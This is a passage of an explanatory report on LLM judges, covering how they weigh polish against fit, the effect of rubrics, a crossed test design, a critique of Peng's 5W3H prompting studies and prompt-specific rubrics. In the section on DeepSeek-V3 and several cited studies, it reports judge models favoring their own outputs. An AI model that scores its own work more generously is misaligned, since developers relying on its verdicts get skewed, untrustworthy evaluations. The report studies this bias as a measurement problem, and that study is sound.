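Individual judges also differ widely from the averages, so how much a judge rewards polish depends partly on which model the developer chooses. When the researchers fitted every judge's weights to one common set of attribute readings, instruction adherence had the largest positive weight for Kimi-K3 and Gemma-4-31B, the two judges that agreed most with the sources' own labels. For Mistral-Small-24B, formatting had the largest positive weight, followed by empathy, although an extra system prompt may have affected that model.

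Judges were most divided about instruction-following. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) supplied 807 of the answer pairs. On 43% of these pairs, at least a third of the judges that gave a clear verdict picked the less popular answer, the highest share for any of the 17 sources. The benchmark's human labels favor only one answer in each pair, so many of the judges must have been wrong, though some of the 21 are very small models.

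Cao and colleagues conclude that judges often see the same qualities but rank them differently. For a question about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which answer was better. All of them found one answer more specific, and all 18 with a stable reading found the other more insightful. Neither side made an obvious mistake, because the better answer depends on whether the user wants a routine to follow or an understanding of how to train. However, the general claim depends on including only stable readings. With that filter, agreement across 19 judges was 91% about attributes and 77% about winners. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement about attributes was also 77%.

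### When polish deserves credit

Polish often helps the reader. Clear answers are easier to use, and headings help people find the relevant part of a long document. Cao and colleagues also checked how often the source had labelled the answer with more of an attribute as better. This happened in 71% of cases for clarity, 62% for readability, 61% for formatting and 59% for verbosity. About two thirds of the pairs have labels based on human preferences. Many of those people had no use for the answers, so the figures may overstate the benefit, but readability probably helps real users somewhat.

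A preference for polish is therefore an error only when it outweighs the difference in fit. Suppose one answer has a fit of 4 and another a fit of 3, where fit already includes whatever clear writing is worth to this reader. The ranking is still right if the judge gives the second answer half a point extra for polish, but it flips if the judge gives 1.5 points extra. In the Neighbor items, one output answers a different request, so the difference in fit is about as large as it can be, yet GPT-4's extra credit for style still flipped many of the verdicts.

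LLMBar and RubricBench, a test covered in "Writing a rubric for one prompt", both include examples chosen because style and substance conflict, so neither can show how often ordinary prompts produce such a conflict. GPT-4's score of 93.5% on LLMBar's natural items suggests that style and substance usually favor the same response.

No fixed bonus for a feature such as length would be right everywhere. In Nectar, a dataset labeled by AI models, the longer answer was labeled better in 79% of pairs. In PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmark criteria, the figure was 27%. Part of this gap comes from how the datasets' creators chose the pairs, but a judge tuned to reward length on Nectar would still do badly on PPE Best-of-K.

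### Whether more detailed instructions help

A developer who dislikes a judge's priorities can specify better ones. Cao and colleagues tried this with four judges by turning the six attributes that best predicted each source's labels into a rubric, which raised agreement with the labels by 1 to 3 percentage points. Recalculating the weights on the same six attributes, without changing the judge's instructions, raised agreement by 2 to 5 points. With all 87 attributes, reweighting raised average agreement across the 21 judges from 66% to 72%.

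Judges can therefore be steered, but the researchers steered them only toward the average preferences in a dataset. They fitted one set of weights for each source, so the judge applies the same priorities to a beginner and an expert who send the same prompt. Steering a judge toward a particular purpose this way would require labels from people with that purpose.

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a judge's instructions matter. It compared judges' scores with human ratings on eight datasets, covering 34 criteria from fluency to logical correctness. Some judges were asked only to rate the quality from 1 to 5. Others received the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", or a full rubric that defined the criterion and described what earns each score.

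The researchers also tested a method with no instructions to the judge. *Perplexity* measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens (words or parts of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading everything before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A fluent, conventional text has low perplexity, and nobody asks the model whether the text is any good. The table shows the correlation of each method with human ratings.

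| Model | Perplexity | Rate the quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | not tested | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Naming the criterion helped most models, but the full rubric added almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo and made Phi-3 worse. For Mistral, perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, matched the human ratings better than any of the prompts did. Perplexity had the greatest advantage on surface qualities of the text. Averaged across models, its correlation with human ratings of readability was 0.73, compared with 0.34 for judges given the full rubric.

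Detailed rubrics did help with less conventional criteria. Replacing the basic request with the full rubric raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.34 on a set of generated stories and from 0.29 to 0.39 on step-by-step reasoning. Models have already learned roughly what good prose is, so defining fluency adds little. Without a definition, though, they may interpret surprise in a story or a missing step in a proof differently from what the researcher means.

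The dataset that comes closest to testing fit gave the worst results. It contains news summaries written to follow a specific request, with human ratings of things such as missing information. All three kinds of prompt had correlations between 0.13 and 0.16, no better than perplexity. A rubric for "missing information" may not help much if the judge can't work out what this reader needed.

A high correlation shows that a judge can agree with human ratings to a similar degree without following any criteria, so agreement is weak evidence that the judge applied them. The correlation doesn't show that judges rely on predictability, since people may also prefer conventional prose.

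All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but longer instructions don't consistently help newer judges either. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a long version of the judge's prompt lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3% but raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 94.8% to 98%.

General advice can also make the answers themselves worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* tested this on two small models, with 30 cases for each kind of task. Adding generic rules to the prompt raised Qwen 2.5 from 4 passes to 22 on extracting data in a strict format, but lowered it from 26 to 9 on answering questions from supplied documents with citations. On the citation task, Llama 3 rose from 19 passes to 22 with the same rules, but fell to 16 with a longer set of general instructions.

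That experiment used fixed checks for things such as valid formatting, citation markers and expected terms rather than a judge, so the result is only an analogy for judging. The practical lesson that still applies is that the drop was visible because the checks tested what each task required. An average over the tasks would have obscured it by combining the loss on one task with the gain on the other.

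### Failures inside a polished report

In LLMBar, the worse output usually has the better style. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) keeps the style about the same and tests whether the judge notices a single failure of substance. The researchers had a language model edit one step or passage in the work of AI research agents to introduce a specific fault, such as an unsupported claim, and leave everything else unchanged. Two people with graduate-level expertise checked that each fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original. This produced 140 pairs with a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 with a fault in its use of tools and 200 with a fault in the final report.

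The judge scored each version separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The best success rates were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. On reports, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 38% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35%. A tie counts as a failure, so a rate below 50% does not mean a judge did worse than guessing. A judge that gives both versions 4 out of 5 has missed the fault but has not preferred the faulty version. Some planted faults may also matter little to a reader, and a judge using a coarse scale could reasonably give both versions the same score.

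Judges did better when they scored individual steps or passages instead of the whole report. With a rubric, GPT-5.4's success rate on reports rose from 38% to 55%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 33% to 57%. But judges that read the whole report were better at detecting topical misalignment, where the text drifts from the question even though each passage may be sound by itself. A developer who breaks an answer into pieces to catch factual errors should therefore also ask the judge whether the whole answer addresses the request.

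Accuracy fell further when the judge had to score the original report higher than all of four to seven faulty versions. Developers often use judges this way, generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

### A crossed test of whether the judge responds to purpose

A crossed test can separate a judge's response to purpose from its taste in writing, which none of these experiments does cleanly. A developer picks several purposes for the same request, gets one output written for each, and has the judge score every output under every stated purpose. A judge that responds to purpose should give higher scores to *matched* combinations, where an output is scored under the purpose it was written for, than to *mismatched* ones.

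The invented scores below return to the two explanations of DNA, one for general readers and one for software engineers, on a five-point scale.

| Judge | Output | Purpose: general readers | Purpose: engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | General text | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| A | Engineers' text | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| B | General text | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B | Engineers' text | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C | General text | 5.0 | 4.5 |
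| C | Engineers' text | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Judge A gives matched outputs an average of 4.25 and mismatched outputs an average of 2.25, a difference of 2 points. Judge B gives both an average of 4, a difference of zero. Judge B scores the general text higher, perhaps because it is smoother, and the stated purpose has no effect on its scores.

The difference removes the influence of polish because every output appears in both averages. Write the score of output i under purpose j as

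sᵢⱼ = qᵢ + pⱼ + fᵢⱼ,

where qᵢ is what the judge gives the output whatever the purpose, pⱼ is how generously it scores under that purpose, and fᵢⱼ is its response to the combination. With two outputs and two purposes, the difference is

D = (s₁₁ + s₂₂)/2 − (s₁₂ + s₂₁)/2 = (f₁₁ + f₂₂)/2 − (f₁₂ + f₂₁)/2.

The terms for polish and generosity cancel, leaving only the response to purpose.

Judge C shows why D isn't enough. Its matched average is 4.25, the same as Judge A's, and its D is 0.5, so the purpose does affect its scores. But it ranks the general text above the engineers' text even when the readers are engineers. Polish has outweighed fit, which is the error that matters. A developer should therefore also report how often the matched output wins under its own purpose. It wins both times for Judge A, but only one time in two for Judges B and C.

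The test depends on each output being better for its own purpose, and people with those purposes need to confirm that it is. Otherwise, a low D may only mean that the texts are interchangeable. The outputs should also avoid phrases such as "for software engineers", which would let a judge match words instead of assessing the explanation (discussed further in "Judging for a particular user"). It also helps to run the judge again without the purpose. Both columns then contain the same input, so D should be about zero for any judge. If D stays near zero when the purpose is restored, the judge was given the purpose but did not use it.

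The closest published designs fill in part of this table. The Neighbor items in LLMBar have outputs for two related instructions, but the judge compares them under only one, which fills a single column. A high score on that column doesn't show that the judge attended to the request, because a judge that always preferred plainer writing would also score high. Kempermann and colleagues had o3 score the same financial and health advice for different clients, which fills several columns, but the advice wasn't written separately for each client.

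Itzhak and colleagues came closer to testing this in their programming study. Judges compared the same two solutions for four users, and their verdicts changed sharply depending on the user. But the judges' instructions also described each user's preferences, which a short statement of purpose might leave out.

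## Scoring an answer against the user's goal

An obvious way to fix a judge that overlooks the user's purpose is to have it score how well each output serves that purpose. Gang Peng, a computer scientist at Huizhou University in China, tried this in three studies in March 2026. In the first, Peng had a judge give each output five generic scores and a sixth, called *goal alignment*, for how well it served the user's actual intent. The DNA explanation for software engineers and the literary essay on a "strategic penalty decision" come from this study.

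### Describing a request in eight parts

Peng's studies test 5W3H, a way of writing prompts that extends the reporter's checklist of who, what, when, where and why. The examples below come from a request for a report on China's electric-car market.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What | The task | Analyze the competition |
| Why | The reason for it | Deciding whether to enter the market |
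| Who | The audience and the writer's role | Senior executives who know the car industry |
| When | Dates and deadlines | 2024 data |
| Where | Place and setting | China only, internal report |
| How to do | Methods | Market shares, Porter's Five Forces (a framework for analyzing competition) |
| How much | Quantities | 2,000 words, five sections |
| How feel | Tone | Professional, based on data |

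Only the first part is required. The user can write the other seven or use a tool from Peng's company, which has a language model draft them from a one-sentence request.

Some of these parts, mainly why and who, describe the purpose. Others are instructions, which may not suit it. For example, a prompt may ask for 2,000 words when one page might be more useful to an executive deciding whether to enter a market.

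The first experiment used 60 tasks: 20 business analyses, 20 technical explanations and 20 travel guides. Each task had three prompts. The simple prompt was a request of 5 to 15 words. The second gave the eight parts as JSON, a format of labelled fields meant for software. The third, the detailed prompt, gave the same parts in ordinary language. Three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Kimi) answered every prompt once, producing 540 outputs, all in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 also judged the outputs.

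Goal alignment has five levels:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Audience, purpose, depth and format all match, and the user can use the output immediately |
| 4 | The output achieves the main goals, with small gaps in depth or detail |
| 3 | The output completes the task but goes in the wrong direction |
| 2 | The output is generic, and the user needs three or more follow-up prompts |
| 1 | The output is irrelevant or misses the purpose completely |

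The scale combines how well the output matches the purpose with how much more work the user has to do, and the two can conflict. A generic market report that heads in the right direction and an essay that heads in the wrong one may both need three follow-ups, yet the essay belongs one level higher.

### The essay and the decision framework

The essay case shows this ambiguity. The essay came from the simple prompt. The detailed prompt named compliance officers as the audience and asked for a structured decision guide with precedents, and a model responded with a matrix that had three severity levels and example cases. Peng reports that the judge gave the essay 4 for overall quality and 2 for goal alignment, and gave the matrix 5 for both.

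The 2 is probably a mistake for a 3. Peng's description of level 3 gives this same example, a user who needed a decision framework and received a literary essay. Peng also describes the gap between the two outputs as two points, but 2 and 5 are three points apart. In the published statistics, simple prompts averaged 4.344 on goal alignment with a standard deviation of 0.825, and 41 of their 180 outputs scored 3. The only whole-number scores that fit those figures are 103 fives, 36 fours and 41 threes, so none of the outputs scored 2.

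The generic score for overall quality also ranked the matrix above the essay, and a 4 was low for a simple prompt, since those outputs averaged 4.9. This case is therefore not a blind spot of the generic score, though the difference between the two outputs was larger on goal alignment.

In the DNA example, the judge gave the textbook account a 3 and the programming analogy a 5 for goal alignment. Peng's discussion of that pair includes no generic scores, so it doesn't show whether a generic judge would have preferred the textbook account.

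In a third case, the prompts asked for an experiment on psychological training for firefighters. The simple prompt produced a template that would suit any field, and it scored 3. The detailed prompt specified a team of 25, three one-hour sessions a week and a budget of 80,000 yuan, and its plan scored 5. No model could have guessed that budget, so the second plan was better largely because the model had been given more information.

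### The two scores pick different winners

Averaged over all tasks, different prompts did best on the generic scores and on goal alignment. The composite in the table is the average of the five generic scores.

| Score | Simple | JSON | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 4.983 | 4.144 | 4.644 |
| Structure | 4.994 | 4.800 | 4.972 |
| Specificity | 4.311 | 3.950 | 4.017 |
| Constraint adherence | 5.000 | 3.139 | 4.467 |
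| Overall quality | 4.900 | 3.967 | 4.533 |
| Generic composite | 4.838 | 4.000 | 4.527 |
| Goal alignment | 4.344 | 4.094 | 4.606 |

A developer would pick the simple prompt if choosing by the composite score, but the detailed one if choosing by goal alignment. The JSON prompt came last on both, partly because models sometimes treated it as a request to write JSON.

Outputs from detailed prompts scored 0.26 points higher on goal alignment than those from simple prompts, a modest lead of 0.37 standard deviations. Most of the lead comes from having fewer outputs that went in the wrong direction. Only 5 outputs from detailed prompts scored 3, compared with 41 from simple prompts, while perfect scores rose only from 103 to 114.

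The effect also depended on the task. Detailed prompts raised goal alignment from 3.82 to 4.50 in business and from 4.42 to 4.78 in technical explanation, but lowered it from 4.80 to 4.53 in travel. Peng's explanation is that people who ask for a Tokyo itinerary mostly want the same thing, while a request to analyze a market could come from an investor, a student or a manager. The earlier calculation about mixed audiences would predict the gains in business and technical explanation, but it doesn't explain why extra detail would make a travel guide worse.

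### Perfect scores for absent constraints

Peng attributes much of the simple prompts' lead on the composite score to a flaw in one of the generic scores, constraint adherence. If a prompt contains no constraints, no output can break any, so every output gets full marks. All 180 outputs from simple prompts scored 5.

Suppose a user needs 500 words and the model returns 700. The output loses points if the prompt states the limit, but scores 5 if the user forgot to state it, even though it is no more useful. A developer can avoid rewarding incomplete prompts by leaving the score blank when there is nothing to check, or by checking the output against the same list of constraints in both cases.

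The flaw is real, but it explains less than Peng suggests. Peng writes that dropping the constraint score reduces the gap between simple and detailed prompts "substantially". The table allows a check. The gaps on the five scores, in order, average

(0.339 + 0.022 + 0.294 + 0.533 + 0.367) / 5 = 0.311.

Without constraint adherence, they average

(0.339 + 0.022 + 0.294 + 0.367) / 4 = 0.256.

So the gap falls from about 0.31 to 0.26, and more than four fifths of it remains.

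Peng suspects that the judge also rewarded simple prompts' outputs for being shorter and more polished. A milder form of the constraint problem may affect task completion scores, since a ten-word request is easier to complete than one with eight parts. Or the detailed prompts' outputs may have been worse in some ordinary respects because the models had to fit more requirements into a limited length. This would help explain their lower specificity, which is odd given that the prompts asked for market shares and data points. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the prompts, the outputs and the standard the outputs had to meet all changed together.

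### A guessed purpose and a stated one

The same double standard affects goal alignment. The judge's instructions for simple prompts are to "infer the MOST LIKELY user intent from context". For structured prompts, they are to "check if output matches explicit specifications". The two kinds of output therefore face different tests:

simple prompt: match between the output and the judge's guess at the purpose

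detailed prompt: match between the output and the text of the prompt

Neither test compares the output with what a user wanted. Peng hid the condition labels from the judge, but the judge still saw the prompts and could easily distinguish a ten-word request from a full specification.

The double standard can favor either simple or detailed prompts. In travel, the judge and the writing model probably assume the same typical tourist, so simple prompts score well. Peng suggests that detailed travel prompts lost points when outputs missed small requirements that only those prompts contained, which is the constraint problem this score was supposed to avoid.

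In business, the guess may have worked against simple prompts. Peng illustrates the instruction with a business executive, who probably wants analysis to act on rather than a general overview. If the judge was given that example, it could have lowered the scores of overviews in the field where simple prompts scored worst. But the judge's prompt in the paper's appendix doesn't include the example, so the judge may never have been given it.

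The study lacked an *independent purpose statement*, a record of what the user wants, written before and apart from the prompts being compared. Peng calls this "gold intent". The judge could then score every output against the same purpose. Without such a record, there may be no user whose purpose the output could serve. The software engineers in the DNA task matter only because the detailed prompt mentions them. If no real engineer needed the explanation, the textbook account failed a requirement that came only from the detailed prompt.

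Peng (2026), in *Intent Signal Theory*, later separated the user's actual intent, a written approximation of it, the prompt and the output. The first study checked outputs from detailed prompts against those prompts and assumed that the prompts matched the user's intent, which hides any mistake in them. If the user was writing for junior engineers but the prompt named senior ones, an output that followed the prompt perfectly would still score 5.

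### A judge that wrote some of the answers

DeepSeek-V3 wrote a third of the outputs it judged, and it gave its own outputs nearly perfect scores for goal alignment. They averaged 4.93 from simple prompts and 5.00 from detailed ones, compared with 4.15 and 4.48 for Qwen-Max's outputs and 3.95 and 4.33 for Kimi's.

Peng attributes this to substantial self-serving bias, but DeepSeek may also have written better answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a comparison that could distinguish these explanations by checking whether a judge favors its own poor answers more than equally poor answers from a model of similar ability. Peng's averages don't allow that comparison.

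The judge's bias toward its own outputs can't explain why detailed prompts scored higher, though. When Peng excluded DeepSeek's outputs, the lead of detailed prompts grew from 0.26 to 0.36 points, because DeepSeek's outputs already averaged 4.93 and had almost no room to improve.

A judge that wrote none of the outputs is still a safer choice. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges can favor their own outputs even when they score against a rubric. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers, though the size of the bias depended on the measure. One judge, Terra, scored its own answers harshly in raw points but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

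### The result reversed in English and Japanese

*Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026) repeated the experiment in English and Japanese with the same tasks and models. This time, simple prompts scored higher than detailed ones on goal alignment, at 4.489 versus 4.228 in English and 4.639 versus 4.439 in Japanese. The table shows how much detailed prompts raised or lowered the score.

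| Tasks | Chinese | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | +0.68 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Technical | +0.37 | −0.02 | −0.53 |
| Travel | −0.27 | −0.62 | −0.03 |
| All | +0.26 | −0.26 | −0.20 |

The large gain in business disappears in both new languages. Only the Chinese scores in this study support the plausible idea that detail helps most when a request is open to interpretation.

Peng nevertheless concludes that the method generalizes, citing four patterns that hold in all three languages. Detailed prompts beat JSON, and so do prompts that a language model expanded from one sentence. The expanded prompts do about as well as the handwritten ones on goal alignment, and JSON scores far below simple prompts on the composite. None of these patterns shows detailed prompts beating simple ones.

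For English, Peng suggests that models treated the labelled headings in the detailed prompts as a form to fill in. That could explain why detailed prompts averaged 2.90 on the generic scores and simple ones 4.13. But the scores for simple prompts are also hard to interpret. English travel guides from simple prompts averaged 4.98 on goal alignment and only 3.29 on the composite. Peng offers this as an example of an inflated composite, although the composite is the lower score. If constraint adherence was again an automatic 5, the other four scores averaged less than 2.9, and a travel guide that poor seems unlikely to serve its reader almost perfectly.

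Peng's papers also give conflicting temperatures for the first experiment. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses words, and at 0 the model gives nearly the same answer each time. The first paper reports a temperature of 0 for every output. The second reuses the Chinese scores but reports 0.7 for simple prompts and 0 for the rest, and the third repeats that account. If the later papers are right, the comparison mixes the effects of detail and randomness. The effect on average scores may be small, but nobody can tell from these data.

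### Almost everything scores 5

The third study, *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026), fixes several of these problems. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the outputs, so DeepSeek scored none of its own outputs. The temperature was 0 throughout. Peng also added two rival prompt formats, CO-STAR and RISEN, and the full study covered 3,240 outputs in three languages.

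Structured prompts got their best result in this study. Simple prompts averaged 4.46 on goal alignment, prompts that a model expanded into 5W3H form averaged 4.93, and CO-STAR and RISEN both averaged 4.98. Handwritten 5W3H prompts averaged 4.68, and in English they again scored below simple prompts for all three models.

Scores this high leave almost no room to tell the formats apart. Each format had 540 outputs, so the RISEN average of 4.983 means that its outputs lost 9 points in total and at least 531 of them scored a perfect 5. Peng ran a statistical test that counts averages within 0.2 points of each other as equivalent, and all three formats passed. But because the scale stops at 5, any two averages above 4.9 are less than 0.1 apart. Peng admits that the formats may differ in ways the score can't show.

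Peng proposes having the judge score outputs from 1 to 100 or compare them in pairs. A longer scale may not help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales across six benchmarks and found that judges agreed with people most on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale. Comparing pairs would force the judge to look for differences, but the judge would still need to know which purpose to judge the outputs against.

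It is also unclear what the judge read. According to the method description, it received the original task and the first 8,000 characters of the output, which would be an improvement because every output would face the same standard. But in the limitations section, Peng writes that structured outputs faced "richer explicit specifications". If the first account is right, the judge had to guess the purpose from the same one-sentence request as the model that expanded the prompts. An average of 4.93 may then mainly reflect agreement between two language models about what a typical user wants.

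Cutting answers off at 8,000 characters is another problem in English, where that leaves roughly 1,300 words. Peng designed the tasks for answers of about 500 to 3,000 words, so the judge may have scored some long reports on less than half their text.

### People were less impressed

In a May follow-up, *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Peng (2026) tested whether goal alignment detects missing details. Peng took 30 full 5W3H prompts, removed one part at a time and collected 2,880 outputs. The judge gave 84.7% of the Chinese outputs a 5. One technical document scored 5 even though it entirely omitted the audience given in the full prompt.

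Peng then had the judge check each part of an output separately against the full prompt. Each part i received a score fᵢ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the overall *fidelity* was

fidelity = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₈f₈,

where the weights w reflect how much each part matters for that kind of task and add up to 1. This removes the double standard, because every output faces the same full prompt, including outputs whose writers never saw all of it. The full prompt is still not a record of what a real user wanted, but it does the same job in the comparison.

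Two human raters scored 60 of the outputs, including 25 that the judge had given 5 for goal alignment but less than 0.8 for fidelity. The raters gave those 25 an average of 3.12 for goal alignment, 1.88 points lower than the judge. Some of that gap is general strictness, because the raters also gave just 3.90 to outputs that had done well on both of the judge's measures. The missing details are therefore associated with a drop of about 0.8 points.

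The raters are also a weak standard for goal alignment, because they agreed with each other barely more than expected by chance (their kappa was 0.006, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). As expected given this disagreement, the judge's goal alignment scores had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with theirs. For fidelity, the correlation was 0.70 between the judge and the raters, and 0.48 between the raters themselves. People seem to find it easier to say whether a particular requirement appears in an output than whether the output as a whole serves an unseen user.

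Fidelity needs more testing too. Peng predicted that removing a part from the prompt would lower fidelity, but this held in only 17% of the comparisons in Chinese, 22% in Japanese and none in English. Models may sometimes guess the missing part correctly, or the measure may be too coarse to detect the drop.

Judges other than Peng's also do poorly on this question. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models clarify tasks in computational science, scores whether the model captured the user's intent. On 80 cases, the kappa between judge and human raters for this score was 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.05 for GPT-5.2. The human raters also disagreed with each other about intent more than about most of the other measures.

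### Counting follow-up prompts

Peng's other measure, *iterations to usability*, counts the follow-up prompts a user sends before getting an output they can use, so 0 means the first answer was good enough. Two answers might both score 4 for quality, yet one is ready to send and the other needs three more requests. The measure does not need a judge, and unlike a judge or an outside rater, the user knows the purpose behind the prompt.

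For the first study, Peng surveyed 20 people who had used the company's 5W3H tool. They reported an average of 3.33 follow-ups before they adopted it and 1.13 afterwards, a drop of 66%. These figures rely on memory, and the survey asked for ranges such as "3–4 rounds", which Peng converted to midpoints. People who had tried the tool and given up on it were probably less likely to take part. The reported occupation shares of 54.5%, 36.4% and 9.1% are also impossible in a group of 20, though they match 6, 4 and 1 out of 11 people.

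Peng also reports that outputs with higher goal alignment needed fewer follow-ups, with a correlation of −0.67, and treats this as support for both measures. But the two measures overlap by definition, because a goal alignment score of 5 means the output needs no further prompting and a 2 means it needs at least three more prompts.

In a larger test in the third study, 50 people used their own tasks and their usual AI model. Each person first sent a one-sentence request, then a 5W3H prompt that the tool had expanded from it, and finally the same prompt with their own corrections. Average satisfaction rose from 3.16 to 3.66 and then 4.04 out of 5. Participants reported an average of 4.05 rounds of interaction without the tool and 1.62 with it.

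All participants went through the three steps in the same order. By the third, they had seen two answers to their own question and probably had a clearer idea of what they wanted. Peng calls this a fundamental limitation and acknowledges that learning and practice almost certainly account for some of the improvement. Peng also recruited the participants through personal networks and social media, and 64% of them worked in technology. A few mistook the expanded prompt for the finished answer, which may have lowered the tool's ratings.

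The count also leaves out work the user does before sending the prompt. Someone who spends five minutes correcting eight fields and then needs one follow-up may save no time compared with someone who sends four quick messages. A low count also shows only that the user stopped asking, perhaps because they gave up or overlooked an error. The section "User ratings compared with finished tasks" covers the difference between satisfaction and success.

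Only 16 of the 50 users accepted the tool's description of their request without changes. Another 25 adjusted one or two parts, and 9 adjusted three or more, so 68% made at least one correction. Peng presents this result as a sign that the expansion is accurate, and for a first draft it may be. But a judge that treats such a draft as the user's purpose will often get at least one part of that purpose wrong.

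### What a fair repeat would need

A fair repeat would start with people who have a real task. Before anyone writes a prompt, each person would write the independent purpose statement, which records who will read the output, what those readers will do with it and what would make it unusable. That person would then type a simple prompt as they normally would, and someone else would use the statement to write the detailed prompt.

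The experiment also needs a third prompt that gives the same information as the 5W3H prompt in a plain paragraph. If it does as well as the 5W3H prompt, the benefit comes from the information, not the eight headings. Peng's comparison with CO-STAR and RISEN doesn't settle this, because those prompts covered different parts of the request and were written by different people.

The judge would see the purpose statement and the output but not the prompt, and would apply the same instructions every time. The judge should come from a developer whose models wrote none of the outputs. All prompts would run at the same temperature, and each would run several times so that one lucky output can't decide a comparison. To avoid giving too many perfect scores, the judge could check the requirements in the statement one by one. The test should also include some mismatched outputs, as in the crossed test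 described earlier.

The people who wrote the statements should then try to use the outputs, in random order and without knowing which prompt produced them. This would test the prompts and the judge separately. If detailed prompts produce more usable outputs but the judge doesn't score them higher, the prompting method works but the score fails to measure the improvement. Peng's studies can't separate the two because their evidence for the prompts is goal alignment, the same measure that needs checking.

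*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses a related design for image generation. It starts with a detailed caption representing the user's full intent, removes a set number of details and lets an assistant ask a simulated user about them. Because the removed details are known, a judge can check the recovered description against the original caption. The final test uses real people. A caption is easier to check than the purpose of a business report, but an evaluation of reports can also fix the full intent first and then make the incomplete prompt from it.

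Someone else should also run the repeat. Peng designed 5W3H, founded the company that sells tools based on it, and ran every stage of the March studies alone. Peng discloses these interests and notes in *Intent Signal Theory* that nobody has independently replicated the findings. The prompts, outputs and scores are public, so another team could start without collecting new data. It could have a different judge score the existing outputs from both prompts against the purpose given in the detailed one. The comparison would still favor the detailed prompts, because the purpose would come from them, but both outputs would be scored against the same purpose.

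## Writing a rubric for one prompt

Peng's human raters agreed far more about whether an output met a particular requirement than about whether it served an unseen user. A *prompt-specific rubric* builds on that difference. It lists criteria for a single prompt, and the judge checks the output against them one at a time instead of scoring overall fit.

### From a purpose to a list of checks

Suppose a parent asks how much liquid painkiller to give a child who weighs 12 kg. For this invented product, the recommended dose is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, and each milliliter contains 24 mg. A generic criterion such as "includes relevant clinical facts" would pass almost any competent answer, including one that explains how the drug works and lists its side effects. But the parent has to fill a syringe, so the answer needs a volume:

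12 kg × 15 mg/kg = 180 mg, and 180 mg ÷ 24 mg/ml = 7.5 ml.

A rubric writer starts from that purpose and works out what it requires, whether or not the prompt states it. The writer then splits the requirements into items that a judge can answer with yes or no. "Gives the dose and how often to repeat it" becomes two items, because an answer may do only one. The writer also gives each item a weight, which is negative if the item describes a fault. The table shows a rubric of this kind applied to a general overview of the drug and to a short, direct answer.

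| Criterion | Weight | Overview | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose as 7.5 ml | 5 | No | Yes |
| Gives the minimum time between doses | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns about other medicines with the same ingredient | 2 | Yes | No |
| Explains when to call a doctor | 1 | Yes | No |
| Gives an adult dose that a parent could mistake for the child's | −4 | Yes | No |

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, turn such verdicts into a score by dividing the points an answer earns by the most it could earn:

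S = Σ wᵢmᵢ / (sum of the positive weights),

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The overview scores (3 + 2 + 1 − 4)/11 = 0.18 and the short answer scores (5 + 3)/11 = 0.73. The weights matter here. The overview meets three of the four desirable criteria and the short answer only two, so a plain count of those four would put the overview first.

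### Criteria written by experts

ResearchRubrics tests research agents on 101 prompts, with 2,593 criteria in all. For each prompt, one person wrote the question and the criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made a final check. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per prompt. The writers had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose subjects they knew, but they were not specialists in the subject of each prompt.

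Many of the criteria cover implicit requirements, which a well-informed person would expect without asking. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects or costs. The best of three commercial agents tested in 2025 earned 68% of the available points. Unmet implicit requirements and poor synthesis of sources together made up 45–50% of the failures in a typical task. The agents did well on clear communication, so a judge that scored mainly for clarity would have missed many of their failures.

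Nine people also marked the agents' reports against the criteria, and the researchers compared these verdicts with those of three judges. They measured agreement using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common verdicts equally. Agreement was 0.72–0.76 when the judges could answer only yes or no, but 0.53–0.57 when they could also answer "partially satisfied". Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.04. Having a model expand the wording lowered it by about 0.2, probably because the extra text changed what some criteria required.

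Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI, and gave each criterion positive or negative points. Sharma and colleagues put the agreement between judge and physicians in HealthBench at 0.709 on the same measure.

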